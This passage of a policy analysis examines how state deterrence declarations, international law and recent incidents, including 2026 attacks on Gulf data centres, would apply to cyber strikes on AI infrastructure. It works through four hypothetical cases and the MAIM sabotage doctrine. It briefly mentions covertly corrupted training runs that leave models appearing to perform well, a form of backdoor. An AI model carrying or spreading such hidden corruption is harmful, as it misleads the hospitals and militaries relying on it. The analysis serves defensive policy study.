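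The newest case is Stryker, a company based in Michigan. It confirmed a global disruption to its network on 11 March 2026, according to Axios' *Hackers join U.S. and Israel's fight with Iran* (2026). A group calling itself Handala claimed responsibility. The Justice Department (2026) said that Iran's intelligence ministry had used one of Handala's domains to take credit for a destructive attack, and that the ministry's sites had also called for the killing of journalists and dissidents. The department seized four domains. CP24's *Iran-linked hackers restore website after U.S. seizes domains* (2026) reported that the group's website was running again a day later, so this response did Iran almost no harm.

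The Record reports that the FBI also linked the seized domains to information stolen from the Albanian government. The diplomatic break and sanctions that followed the 2022 attack on Albania had not stopped the ministry from attacking a much more powerful target. European responses to other recent incidents, including those at the Norwegian dam and the Polish energy sites in 2025, have followed the same pattern of attribution, protest and sanctions.

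### Armed responses during wars

Governments have occasionally used bombs against hackers. In August 2015 an American drone killed Junaid Hussain, a British hacker who had joined Islamic State, near Raqqa in Syria. He had published the personal details of American military personnel, but he was also recruiting people in the West and encouraging them to carry out attacks. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed a Hamas cyber unit, after an attempted cyber attack on Israeli targets. Israel said it had stopped the attempt before the strike.

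Both strikes took place during wider fighting. The United States had been bombing Islamic State in Syria for almost a year. Israel and armed groups in Gaza were exchanging fire that weekend, with hundreds of rockets launched at Israel. A government already at war with a group does not have to decide whether a cyber attack justifies starting a war, and one more strike adds little risk. A group such as Hamas also cannot retaliate as Russia or China could. The two cases show that governments may treat enemy hackers as military targets in wartime, but they provide very little evidence about whether the United States would bomb a Russian military unit over a cyber attack that blacked out part of Ohio.

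The 2026 war with Iran has added cases with the same limitation. According to CSIS's *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran?*, the war began on 28 February with American and Israeli strikes, reportedly accompanied by cyber operations. The following Wednesday, Israel bombed a military compound in Tehran that it said contained the cyber warfare headquarters of the Revolutionary Guards, part of Iran's armed forces. Israel said the compound also held the Guards' intelligence directorate, so it had reasons for the strike unrelated to hacking. Miller's *Israel says it knocked out Iran’s cyber warfare headquarters* reported that the extent of the damage was unclear. The Soufan Center (2026) describes the strike as part of a campaign in which Israel also tracked Iranian commanders and cut communications near government buildings.

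In June, Walla's *מפקד יחידת ההאקרים האיראנית "חנדלה" חוסל בתקיפה במהלך המלחמה עם איראן* (2026) reported that a strike during the war with Iran had killed Handala's commander. Israel National News' *Commander of Handala hacker group eliminated* (2026) named him as Yahya Hosseini Panjaki and cited a Telegram channel connected to the Revolutionary Guards. An officer running operations for Iran's intelligence ministry would have been a likely target in that war whatever his unit did.

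The strikes did not end the attacks. Handala hit Stryker a week after the bombing of the headquarters. At the end of June, Israel's cyber chief said that Iranian attacks on the country had surged that year, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran cyberattacks on Israel surged in 2026, Israeli cyber chief says* (2026). It is hard to find any sign that the strikes deterred anyone, but the surge does not prove that they failed, because Iran might have done more damage without them and the war gave it more reason to attack.

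### Public support for retaliation

Since 2011, American policy has been to judge an attack by the harm it does, whatever the weapon. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether the public agrees in a survey experiment published in 2019. Almost 1,100 Americans, recruited through an online labour market, read about an attack on American infrastructure. The nine scenarios varied the means (cyber, conventional or nuclear) and the effects (economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout). The public did distinguish between weapons that did similar harm. In an early account for Good Authority, Kreps and Schneider reported that after an attack that killed thousands, 42% supported air strikes if it was a cyber attack, 55% if it was conventional and 62% if it was nuclear. The difference is large enough to lower an attacker's estimate of r, but 42% is still a lot of people, and a president facing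 thousands of real deaths might find the public much angrier than respondents to a hypothetical question.

*Responding to Uncertainty* notes in its review of the research that it is unclear why the weapon matters. Doubt about who is responsible may be part of the reason. The paper argues that support for retaliation depends heavily on how certain and how quick attribution is. *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, an experiment with 2,025 Americans, also found less support when attribution was less certain, although people gave friendly countries more benefit of the doubt than rivals. If so, a and r are not independent, because an attacker who hides well is less likely to be identified and, if identified with some remaining doubt, less likely to face a forceful response.

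Leal and Musgrave (2023) found that Americans favour retaliation in kind but are willing to go further as deaths and economic damage increase. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes a crisis scenario in which about 52% of 800 respondents chose to de-escalate and 30% chose a small diplomatic or economic step. Officials may be no more eager to escalate. Kreps and Schneider cite war games in which American decision-makers were more likely to ignore a cyber attack than to answer it with military force.

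Real incidents have put little pressure on presidents to do more. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reported a poll in which only 48% of Americans had seen much news about the SolarWinds operation. More people knew about the pipeline shutdown, 85% a week later according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, but criminals had caused it and the fuel was soon flowing again.

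### Empty threats or successful deterrence

Kello (2021) argues in *Cyber legalism* that Western countries have a "punishment problem", in that their leaders keep warning about the gravity of hostile cyber operations but the operations continue. The limited evidence in the table supports him. A state that steals government emails, wipes a company's computers or hides in a water utility's network can expect to be named eventually and to face sanctions and criminal charges, but it has little reason to expect an air strike.

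No government had promised air strikes in response to incidents like those in the table, and most would not call them armed attacks. None of the six is known to have directly killed anyone. A government that imposes sanctions after a theft is not going back on a threat to use force after a catastrophe.

NotPetya is the hardest case for this defence. It caused enormous economic damage, which might have counted as an armed attack under the legal view that France published two years later. But the losses were spread across many companies in many countries, and the United States had not promised to defend Ukraine, the main target.

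No state has yet used a cyber attack to cause mass casualties in the United States or any other NATO country. States may fear retaliation, see little to gain from blacking out a foreign city in peacetime, or find lasting damage harder to do than it looks. The absence of such attacks fits all three explanations, because a government that considers an attack and decides against it leaves no public trace. Even if fear is the reason, the declaration may have added very little, since Russia and China knew that the United States had a powerful military before it published a cyber strategy.

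The best evidence would be an attacker's own records, such as a plan its leaders scaled down because they expected a military response. Later statements by officials are much weaker evidence, as the dispute over Iraq's motives in 1991 shows. American intelligence agencies may already have some evidence of the first kind, but they would be reluctant to reveal it.

Comparing targets could also help show whether the threats deter attacks. Russia has caused blackouts by cyber attack in Ukraine but not in any NATO country, which is consistent with successful deterrence. However, Russia has been fighting Ukraine since 2014, so it has stronger motives there as well as less to fear. The attack on Polish energy sites in December 2025 is a better test, because Poland is a NATO member. If the attackers tried to cut off the power and failed, the prospect of a NATO response did not deter them. If they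 chose their targets to avoid a blackout, they may have been respecting a limit. Nobody outside the Russian government is likely to know which it was.

A crisis would test American threats more severely than peacetime does. American agencies said in 2024 that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon was positioning itself to disrupt infrastructure in a future crisis or conflict, so its restraint in peacetime is only weak evidence that the threats work. The case for deterrence would be much stronger if China left that access unused during a serious clash over Taiwan while using other means of pressure. No such case exists, and Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* notes that two nuclear-armed powers of similar strength have never used cyber operations against each other in a military crisis. A related Atlantic Council analysis accepts that cyber operations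 have rarely led to escalation in day-to-day competition, but finds no evidence that this would hold in a crisis. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) likewise treats the present stability as dependent on circumstances, and considers how cyber capabilities might lead to war if those changed.

The response to a cyber attack that killed hundreds of people in a NATO country would be better evidence of whether the threats are believable than the record so far. If the victim and its allies knew who was responsible but replied only with sanctions, few governments would believe the declarations afterwards. A reply with force would suggest that they had held back for so long because earlier attacks were less serious.

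The war with Iran is the nearest thing to a test of these threats so far, but it is a poor one. The United States was already bombing Iran when Handala attacked Stryker, so threatening military force could do little more to deter Iran. Iran still did not cause a deadly blackout or anything like it in the United States, perhaps because it lacked the means or feared heavier bombing.

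## How a cyber strike on AI infrastructure would be judged under these declarations

No government appears to have said publicly that it would respond with force to a cyber attack on AI infrastructure. The general declarations still apply, because they depend on how much harm an attack does, and few are limited to a list of protected sites. But an intruder in a data centre's network might copy a model, spoil a training run, wreck the chips or cut power to the surrounding region, and the declarations treat these very differently.

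### AI's status as critical infrastructure

A 2001 US statute defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. A large enough data centre could meet that definition, but the government organises protection by sector. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* lists 16 designated sectors, with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) as national coordinator. AI was not among them in August 2026 (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*).

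The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants the president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) defines the sector broadly to include model weights, data centres, chip factories and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. It applies a test that CISA proposed: the assets must serve a common function, their loss must be debilitating, existing rules must leave a gap, and designation must help. Nothing in the test concerns retaliation. Johnson reports that designated sectors get priority for federal help, such as incident response, security software and threat intelligence, often free of charge.

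Industry groups were still lobbying for critical infrastructure designation in late November. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) cites sources who think its main effect would be more surveillance of AI's critics. Designation would not amount to a threat against foreign attackers, but it might help indirectly by settling who is in charge. Representative Andy Ogles complained at a House hearing that current rules do not make clear which agency would lead the response to an attack on a data centre, according to ClearanceJobs' *Congress Questions Whether AI Data Centers Should Be Declared Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Time that agencies spend on that question would delay attribution.

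### AI in the March 2026 strategy

The White House's March 2026 cyber strategy goes further than the list of sectors. It names data centres, along with the energy grid, water utilities and hospitals, among the critical infrastructure the White House will "identify, prioritize, and harden" (p. 5). It also promises to secure the "data, infrastructure, and models that underpin U.S. leadership in AI" (p. 6). The word "models" extends the promise from buildings and machines to the weights stored in them. The strategy adds that "protecting our national intellectual advantage will be paramount" (p. 6).

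All of these are promises of better defence. The threat not to confine responses to the "cyber" realm comes on page 4, in a passage about cyber threats of every kind, and the White House does not connect it to AI. A foreign government could reasonably make the connection, and the White House's *White House Unveils President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) says that adversaries are among the intended readers. But that government would learn only that data centres are on the same list as hospitals. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 did not add a threat either. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) says the plan declared data centre construction a national security imperative, which is a reason to build such sites quickly.

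The most explicit official statement about AI sites came in October 2026, when Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, warned that cables, data centres and AI facilities across the region could be hit if war with the United States broke out again. *Iran threatens Gulf data centres* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026, reprinted from Al Jazeera) reports the warning, and *Inside America's $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet PressTV, gives the same account. Andreas Krieg of King's College London took the threat seriously but doubted that Iran could systematically destroy the Gulf's digital infrastructure. He thought Rezaei had identified a new category of strategic target, one that ties the Gulf's economic plans to American technological power.

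### Private owners, military customers and foreign soil

Private ownership makes little legal difference. An attack on a company's building can be an attack on the state where it stands, and Koh drew no distinction between public and private dams when he set out the American test. The government took up the cases of Sony, Colonial Pipeline and Stryker, all private companies. Ownership matters more for evidence, because a company usually finds the intruder first and may have commercial reasons to delay disclosing the intrusion.

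Military use of a data centre affects how an attack on it would be judged. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud programme worth $9 billion. ARI reports that in 2026 the Pentagon made Palantir's Maven system a permanent programme, and that American forces used AI on classified data for targeting in Iran. In peacetime, an attack that interrupts such work looks more like a use of force than one that interrupts online shopping. During a war, the same contracts can make the site a lawful target. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for putting Gulf data centres to military use. The argument has some merit, but military use does not by itself entitle an enemy to ignore the harm to banks and hospitals that share the building.

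When a data centre is attacked abroad, the legal victim is usually the host country. In its 2003 judgment on the Iranian oil platforms, the International Court of Justice said that an attack on the tanker *Texaco Caribbean* was not in itself an attack on the United States, whoever owned the ship, because it did not fly the American flag. An American-owned data centre in Bahrain is in much the same position. If a strike on it amounted to an armed attack, Bahrain could claim self-defence and ask the United States for help. The United States would find it harder to claim that it had been attacked itself, although its 2011 cyber strategy includes defending "our partners, and our interests".

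### Attacks on data centres in the war with Iran

The 2026 war tested some of this, but with drones and missiles instead of computer code. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the March attacks on Amazon knocked out two of the three groups of data centres in the company's Emirati region. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called them the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size.

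On 2 April Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed an Amazon centre in Bahrain, according to China Daily (2026). On 21 July they claimed to have destroyed Amazon's infrastructure there with cruise missiles. Aaj TV could not verify the claim at the time (*Iran says it strikes Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain*, 2026), but satellite images later showed extensive damage, according to a CNN article carried by Egypt Independent, *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). By CNN's count, Iran and the United States had between them attacked at least five data centres in the region by early August. In mid-September, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that Amazon's Emirati and Bahraini sites were still offline.

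Iran at various times described the attacks as a response to American strikes on Iranian civilian sites, as revenge for assassinations, and as strikes on a company that served American military intelligence. The first two are reprisals, which states have a duty to avoid. The third is an argument that the building was a military target, and it is by far the strongest if the facts support it.

The American government did not publicly treat the attacks on Amazon as a separate ground for force. Its strikes on Iran on 11 July were a response to an attack on a commercial ship, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces Finish Latest Round of Strikes Against Iran* (2026). The strikes of 29 July came eight days after Iran's cruise missile attack in Bahrain, but CENTCOM's *U.S. Strikes IRGC Targets After Attempted Iranian Attacks* (2026) attributes them to an attempted missile attack on American forces the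 day before. CNN, however, reported that the United States responded to Iran's campaign by hitting an Iranian data centre. CENTCOM's published target lists mention command centres and communication networks, which neither confirms the report nor rules it out.

The host countries seem to have put more effort into protection. Six people told Reuters that the United Arab Emirates is quietly revising its plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus, one of the largest outside the United States (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026).

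Data centres became targets in the war in Ukraine too. In October the Russian technology and AI company Yandex said a drone attack had completely shut down its data centre in the Vladimir region (*Russia’s Yandex Says Data Center in Vladimir Shut Down After Drone Attack*, The Moscow Times, 2026). The attack was one of a wave of Ukrainian strikes on Yandex that disrupted daily life across Russia (Benson, *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, 2026).

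American policy is to judge an attack by its effects, so a missile that ruins a server hall is at least as serious as a cyber attack that does the same. The United States never singled out the attacks on Amazon, which therefore suggests that it gave AI sites no special status. This is weak evidence, though, because the United States was already bombing Iran and did not need another reason to do so.

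### Case A: an intruder copies model weights

The four cases below assume peacetime, a site in the United States and a foreign state behind the operation. No government has ruled on facts like these, so the judgments are inferences from published texts and past incidents.

Suppose hackers copy the weights of a leading AI model and the company finds out four months later. The model still works and customers notice nothing. Attribution would probably take weeks to months after the discovery, as it did for SolarWinds.

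Copying a file is espionage under the law. Even the broad American view of self-defence requires some force, and copying involves none. The declarations go a little further than the law. The 2011 strategy was meant to deter espionage too, and the 2026 strategy describes the theft of intellectual property as one of the greatest threats to the world economy, but its promised response to online espionage is to "unveil and embarrass" it.

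An ally whose AI model weights were stolen could ask NATO for consultations under Article 4 but would have no case under Article 5. Nuclear policy would not apply. Judging by past cases, the response would probably be criminal charges, sanctions and perhaps the expulsion of diplomats. None of these would get the weights back, and countermeasures are also a poor fit because the theft is already over.

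### Case B: an intruder secretly corrupts a training run

In this case somebody alters a training run so that the finished model is useless, and the company discovers it after three months of computing on 100,000 chips. If a chip rents for $2.50 an hour, an assumed price, the loss is

100,000 chips × 2,160 hours × $2.50 = $540 million.

Attribution would probably take longer than in any of the other cases. Training runs also fail without sabotage, so engineers would first have to show that someone had interfered. The United States was slow to blame Russia even for NotPetya, which was obviously an attack from the first day, and it might never confidently attribute a corrupted training run.

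The operation is a cyber attack, because it corrupts a system, but it breaks no equipment and the company can repeat the run. Most published legal positions would probably place it below a use of force. Even on the French view of economic damage, a loss of half a billion dollars at one company is a weak basis for claiming an armed attack. The victim state could protest, impose sanctions or, if it could show that the operation broke international law, take countermeasures while the interference continued.

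Under the 2011 declaration, the White House could call a cyber strike on AI infrastructure a hostile act, and the strike might count as "serious economic harm" under the Pentagon's 2015 strategy. It would justify consultation within NATO. The United States has never linked its nuclear policy to such a strike. Going by past incidents, the attacker could expect sanctions and criminal charges if investigators identified it, and no public response otherwise.

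A subtler operation would leave the model usable. ARI warns of attacks that let AI systems "perform seemingly well" while malicious code spreads through them. If a hospital or an air force relied on such a model and people died, those deaths would count towards the scale of the attack. But the victim state would have to trace them back to the attack through months of decisions by the developer and the user, and such indirect harm is harder to treat as force.

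### Case C: a cyber attack ruins the chips at one site

Suppose an attack permanently ruins every AI chip at a single site but hurts nobody. The owner would notice at once but would have to rule out a power or cooling fault. Identifying the attacker might take weeks or months, about as long as for the theft of the weights, though a government would probably assign more people to the investigation.

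The cost depends mainly on the size of the site. Chip makers rarely publish prices, but Nvidia's chief executive said in 2024 that its newest AI chip would cost $30,000 to $40,000. At an assumed $40,000 a chip, and 2 kilowatts of power for each chip with its cooling and other equipment, the losses are roughly these:

| Size of site | Chips | Value of chips | Compared with NotPetya ($10 billion) |
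|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megawatts | 50,000 | $2 billion | One fifth |
| 500 megawatts | 250,000 | $10 billion | Equal |
| 1 gigawatt | 500,000 | $20 billion | Double |

The figures leave out networking equipment, lost business and the wait for new chips, so the full loss would be larger. They are also for the worst case, in which the attack destroys everything. The company would probably still have its models, because operators of large systems keep copies elsewhere.

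NotPetya caused $10 billion in losses but led only to sanctions and criminal charges, so a loss of that size does not by itself bring a military response. A cyber strike that destroyed AI chips would make a stronger legal case for one, even with smaller losses, because the damage would be physical and in one place, and a single state could say it was the victim.

Stuxnet is the closest legal precedent. Under Koh's test, destroying thousands of chips looks like the damage a bomb would do, so the United States would probably call it a use of force and claim a right of self-defence. Other governments would probably agree that it was a use of force but disagree about whether it was an armed attack, as the Tallinn experts did over Stuxnet. Even on the American view, a missile strike in response would have to be necessary.

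The Pentagon's 2015 category of "significant consequence" covers serious damage to property, and the 2011 declaration rules out no means of response. NATO would consult but would be unlikely to invoke Article 5 unless people died. The 2018 nuclear review's reference to infrastructure, read literally, covers a data centre, but nobody at the Pentagon suggested that equipment losses alone would be extreme enough for a nuclear response. The most likely response is sanctions, criminal charges and perhaps a secret cyber operation. Air strikes are conceivable, unlike in a case of stolen model weights, but nothing in the peacetime record suggests they would follow.

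### Case D: a power failure kills people and stops military services

The last attack cuts off electricity to a whole region for four days in winter. Forty people die, and a data centre that hosts military services goes down. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* quotes Dave Wulf, a former Homeland Security official, as saying that an attack on a substation or water system could easily take down a data centre's AI, on which other sectors rely.

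The government would have strong reasons to hurry, and intelligence agencies might privately reach a confident conclusion within days or weeks. They would probably need longer to produce evidence they were willing to publish.

This blackout would probably count as an armed attack, mostly because it killed people. That makes it similar to Koh's examples, though deaths from cold are less direct than deaths in a flood, and a cautious government might hesitate if the link between the blackout and the deaths was unclear. The military outage strengthens the case. The AI infrastructure makes very little legal difference, and the answer would be almost the same if the blackout had killed the same people in a region with no data centres.

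Every American declaration since 2011 leaves open the use of force in this case, and if the attack were on an allied country, it would be the strongest of the four cases for invoking Article 5. It is less clear how nuclear policy would apply. The 2018 and 2022 reviews are both broad enough to cover the attack, but forty deaths are far fewer than the thousands of casualties in Soofer's example. The danger would be greater if the services that failed included missile warning or nuclear command.

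No cyber attack in peacetime has killed this many people in an allied country, so no past response is a direct guide. Sanctions would be almost certain. Force would be most likely if the attacker still had access to the grid and engineers could not end that access, since those conditions would also satisfy the legal requirement of necessity.

### The four cases compared

The NATO row assumes that the site is in an allied country covered by the treaty.

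| | A: weights copied | B: training run corrupted | C: chips ruined | D: deadly power failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely attribution time | Weeks to months after discovery | Many months, perhaps never | Weeks to months | Days or weeks in private, longer in public |
| Legal class | Espionage | Probably below a use of force | Probably a use of force; armed attack disputed | Probably an armed attack |
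| US declaration | Covered as a hostile act; the 2026 text promises exposure | Covered as a hostile act, with a weak case for force | All means open; legal claim to self-defence likely | All means open; strongest claim to self-defence |
| NATO position | Consultation | Consultation | Consultation; Article 5 unlikely | Article 5 plausible |
| US nuclear policy | Not relevant | Not relevant on any official explanation so far | Very unlikely to qualify | Unlikely with 40 deaths; more dangerous if nuclear warning or command failed |
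| Response the record suggests | Charges, sanctions, expulsions | Sanctions if attributed, otherwise nothing public | Sanctions, charges, perhaps a secret cyber operation | Sanctions; force possible |

### The same attacks in other places

If the strike hit a NATO country, much would depend on how that country interprets the law. France could argue that ruining $10 billion of chips was an armed attack, but the Netherlands and Britain have published more cautious tests for what counts as one. American ownership of the target would not change the formal procedure, though the United States would probably take more interest and share more intelligence. The British and French nuclear declarations leave some doubt about whether they cover a lethal blackout, but they very probably do not cover the other three cases.

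American promises in the Gulf are weaker and less uniform. The United States has no equivalent of Article 5 with Bahrain or the Emirates, and its 2023 agreement with Bahrain mainly commits the two governments to consult if either is attacked. President Trump's executive order of October 2025 goes further for Qatar. It treats an armed attack on Qatar's territory or critical infrastructure as a threat to American peace and security and includes military action among the possible responses, though a later president could revoke it. A Qatari data centre therefore has more formal protection than a much larger Emirati one, provided that the attack is grave enough to count as an armed attack and the site counts as critical infrastructure.

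If the site were in China, the United States would be an obvious suspect. China has not said whether AI sites belong to the critical infrastructure it promises to protect. It also claims a right to protect its data from theft, so it might object to the theft of model weights as strongly as to damaged machines. Its no-first-use pledge rules out a nuclear response in all four cases, though the pledge would be least certain if a power failure also disabled China's nuclear forces.

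China has been reluctant to endorse a right of self-defence in cyberspace, but after an attack that ruined its chips it could invoke the United States' own broad view of that right. China could also find it harder than the United States to replace the chips, because Washington began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, so losing the same number might delay a Chinese project for longer.

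### Lost lead as a form of harm

The corrupted training run may harm the country more than the ruined chips at a 100-megawatt site, even though it costs about a quarter as much and counts as much less serious under the law. Suppose the victim's best AI project was six months ahead of its rival's and the corruption delays it by three months, halving the lead. If AI of that generation brings a military advantage, or speeds up development of the next generation, those three months could be worth far more than $540 million.

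No published threshold covers the loss of a lead in AI. Governments have named deaths, physical damage, economic loss and long outages of essential services, all of which outsiders can at least partly see. Nobody outside a leading project knows exactly how far ahead it is, and the people inside may be wrong about it. The harm also lies mostly in the future and depends on what the rival does in the meantime, whereas the Tallinn Manual gives more weight to harm that follows quickly and directly. The same problem arose with Stuxnet, which was presumably meant to delay Iran's nuclear programme, but the legal argument has been mainly about the damage to the centrifuges.

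American export controls are a good reason not to count a lost lead in AI when judging whether a cyber strike is an armed attack. They are meant to slow China's progress in AI and may have delayed it more than a single act of sabotage would. If delay were enough to make an armed attack, China could claim a right to use force in response to a trade restriction. A rule could prevent this by requiring an intrusion into the victim's systems, but the test would then depend on the method as well as the effects, which the United States and NATO have tried to avoid.

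Two American documents might be read broadly enough to cover a cyber strike on AI infrastructure. The Pentagon's 2015 category includes serious harm to foreign policy, although it sets no threshold for war. The 2022 nuclear review refers to attacks with "strategic effect" without defining the phrase. A president who believed that a rival had sabotaged the AI project on which American superiority depended could call the effect strategic. That would go well beyond any official explanation so far, and allies would have little reason to accept the claim on secret evidence about a lead they could not measure.

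An attacker may read the published thresholds and conclude that corrupting a training run is fairly safe, while the victim's leaders regard it as a grave blow. The risk of miscalculation seems greater here than for a blackout, where both sides would recognise the harm. Deterrence by punishment is also weakest here, because the attacker could gain a lot, has a fair chance of staying hidden and can expect only sanctions if caught. Protection therefore has to come mainly from denying the attacker that gain. Developers save copies of a model during training and can restart from an earlier one, but this helps only if they find the corruption soon, because every copy saved after the attack contains it too.

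## Limited strikes on AI projects and proposals for clearer thresholds

Suppose a government believes that a rival is about to gain a decisive lead in AI. It wants only to set the rival's project back by six months, so it plans an operation that would kill nobody and leave the power grid alone. Its officials read everything the rival has published about cyber attacks to find out how the rival would respond.

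Under the declarations, the response to an attack depends mainly on its effects. American officials have said that the attack's purpose also matters, but the victim has to infer it. An intruder in a data centre's power controls may want to stop one training run or may be rehearsing a regional blackout, and the traces could look the same in both cases.

No major power has promised a milder response to a limited strike. The law requires any forceful response to be necessary and proportionate, but the victim is the first to judge whether its own response meets that test. The declarations also let the victim decide when a response is "warranted", or decide "case by case". Given the same evidence, a president who wanted to avoid a war could accept the claim that the attacker meant only to cause a delay, and another president could reject it.

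The attacker could tell the victim that its aim was narrow and that it will now stop, but that would be a confession. In the condition for deterrence, a × r × C > B, confessing raises a, the chance of being identified, to 1. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the delay is worth 10 units to the attacker, sanctions would do it 40 units of harm, and the victim is 80% likely to impose them on a culprit it has identified. If the attacker has a 20% chance of being found out, its expected loss is 0.2 × 0.8 × 40 = 6.4 units, so the strike is worthwhile. If it confesses, its expected loss is 32 units. It will probably keep quiet unless it fears that silence would lead to something much worse than sanctions.

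### Two arguments about limited strikes

The argument that the declarations deter limited strikes goes like this:

1. A state that wants only to delay a rival's project has a limited amount to gain.
2. Because of the declarations, it cannot rule out a response far larger than its strike, including military force.
3. A state will not risk a very large loss for a limited gain.
4. Therefore the declarations deter limited strikes.

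The weakest premise is that the gain is limited. If a government thinks its rival is close to superintelligence, it may see a six-month delay as a matter of survival. The premise about risk also ignores probability. States accept small chances of disaster, and the peacetime record suggests the chance of a military response to a spoiled training run is very small. The argument works best for a state that is only mildly worried about its rival and doubts it could hide its own role.

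The opposing argument is that the declarations make limited strikes more dangerous:

1. Some governments will strike anyway, because they fear a rival's success more than retaliation.
2. The declarations promise such a government nothing in return for restraint, so they give it no reason to spoil a training run instead of wrecking the whole site.
3. They also give it a reason to hide, which leaves the victim guessing who struck and why.
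4. A victim that guesses wrong may treat a limited strike as the start of a larger attack.
5. Therefore limited strikes are more dangerous than they would be if governments had said how they would treat them.

The reply is that attackers look at more than the declarations. Governments have answered lesser cyber attacks with lesser responses for more than a decade, and most published legal positions treat ruined machines as more serious than lost computing time. An attacker can infer from this that a less destructive attack will probably bring a milder response. Attackers also hid their identities long before 2011, so the declarations explain little of that secrecy.

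The reply is weaker in a crisis. If a data centre that handled military traffic failed during a standoff over Taiwan, the victim would have little reason to rely on the peacetime record, and a frightened government is also the hardest to deter.

Both arguments could be right, because a vague threat might reduce the number of limited strikes while making each one more dangerous. Both effects are probably small in peacetime, but the added danger seems likely to matter more in a crisis.

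### The sabotage ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy*

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would make the threat of limited strikes a source of stability. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, which they published in March 2025, they call the mutual fear of sabotage Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A rival's options form a ladder:

- espionage, to find out how far the project has got
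- covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run
- open cyber attacks on data centres or on the power and cooling they need
- physical attacks on data centres.

After these steps, the escalation ladder leads to wider hostilities. The paper calls on the AI powers to make the ladder clear to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyber attack on an AI project for the start of a general war. It also recommends putting large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would endanger fewer people. Finally, it recommends letting rivals see some of what happens inside the data centres, so that a government would be less likely to order an attack out of ignorance.

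The steps of escalation correspond poorly to the law on the use of force. An attacker that moved from spoiling a training run to destroying chips might think it had escalated by one step, while the victim might conclude that it now had a right to use force.

### Claiming a right to sabotage while threatening to punish it

A government that adopted the ladder would have to reconcile it with its own declarations. The United States, for example, would be saying that it might sabotage a Chinese AI project it considered dangerous, while warning that Chinese sabotage of an American project could lead to any response, including military force. Both operations would count the same under a test based on effects.

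The United States could accept the same treatment from China, but it would be telling American companies that it would tolerate some foreign sabotage of their work. It could call its own sabotage self-defence, but that would be hard to justify in law, because training a model is not an armed attack, and the possibility that a lead might be used for one later does not make an attack imminent. Or it could sabotage in secret and say nothing, as it has done over Stuxnet. That would avoid an open contradiction, but it would also give up the shared understanding that is supposed to keep the escalation ladder safe.

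Governments already accept a similar contradiction over espionage, which they all practise and complain about. They tolerate it partly because it usually doesn't break anything. They would find it much harder to tolerate sabotage of a project they consider vital.

### Replies on triggers and retaliation

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford rejects the earlier paper's scheme, which is based on a parallel with nuclear deterrence. One reason to doubt the parallel is that a missile launch is a distinct event visible to satellites, whereas an AI project advances gradually inside a company. Two governments might sincerely disagree about whether a project had become dangerous enough to sabotage. If there were more than two AI powers, the victim of sabotage would also have more suspects.

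*Refining MAIM*, a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines what would have to change for the scheme to meet the conditions for deterrence. It cites a 2023 article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, proposed an international moratorium on advanced AI development and said its members should be willing to destroy "a rogue datacenter by airstrike". MIRI points out that this approach assumes there is a level of AI progress that states can detect and interrupt in time to prevent AI smarter than people. A treaty could at least define that level in advance. Without one, each state chooses its own trigger and its rivals have to guess what it is.

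In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that capable states would probably threaten to sabotage dangerous projects with or without a scheme, and that stabilising measures could turn those threats into deterrence. This is a good answer to the charge that the paper invented the danger, but it does not by itself settle which projects would justify sabotage or what the victim may do afterwards.

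*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* includes in its research agenda the question of how a state could keep retaliation narrow, and suggests showing that strikes would hit only data centres and not cities. Trading strikes on data centres one for one would do more harm to the side with fewer sites, even though it may seem proportionate. International law also does not allow a strike solely as retaliation.

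The same agenda raises the problem of "breakout times", meaning how quickly a country could rebuild its AI capabilities after losing them. According to the agenda, these times may be very short, even with limited computing power, if AI systems can automate AI research. A state that wanted a lasting delay would then have to strike repeatedly. Under the doctrine that lets a victim add related attacks together, a series of limited strikes could count as an armed attack even if no single strike did.

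### A named red line for AI sites

A government could announce that a destructive cyber attack on its largest AI sites would bring a severe response. There is a partial precedent from June 2021, when President Biden gave President Putin a list of 16 critical infrastructure sectors that he said should be off limits. Biden told reporters that the United States would respond to violations with its own cyber capabilities. AI was not one of the 16 sectors.

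A red line would be most useful against sabotage of training runs, which a rival may see as only a commercial loss. A red line that named AI sites would correct that mistake before anyone acted on it.

Red lines are most needed against the kind of sabotage that is hardest to prove. A government might spend a year trying to find out whether a training run had failed by accident, while its rivals watched to see whether it would carry out its threat. It would also have to say whether an outage of a few hours crossed the line. If rivals drew the same line around their own sites, American sabotage would become riskier too.

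A red line limited to the physical destruction of equipment would be much easier to enforce, but it would leave out spoiled training runs.

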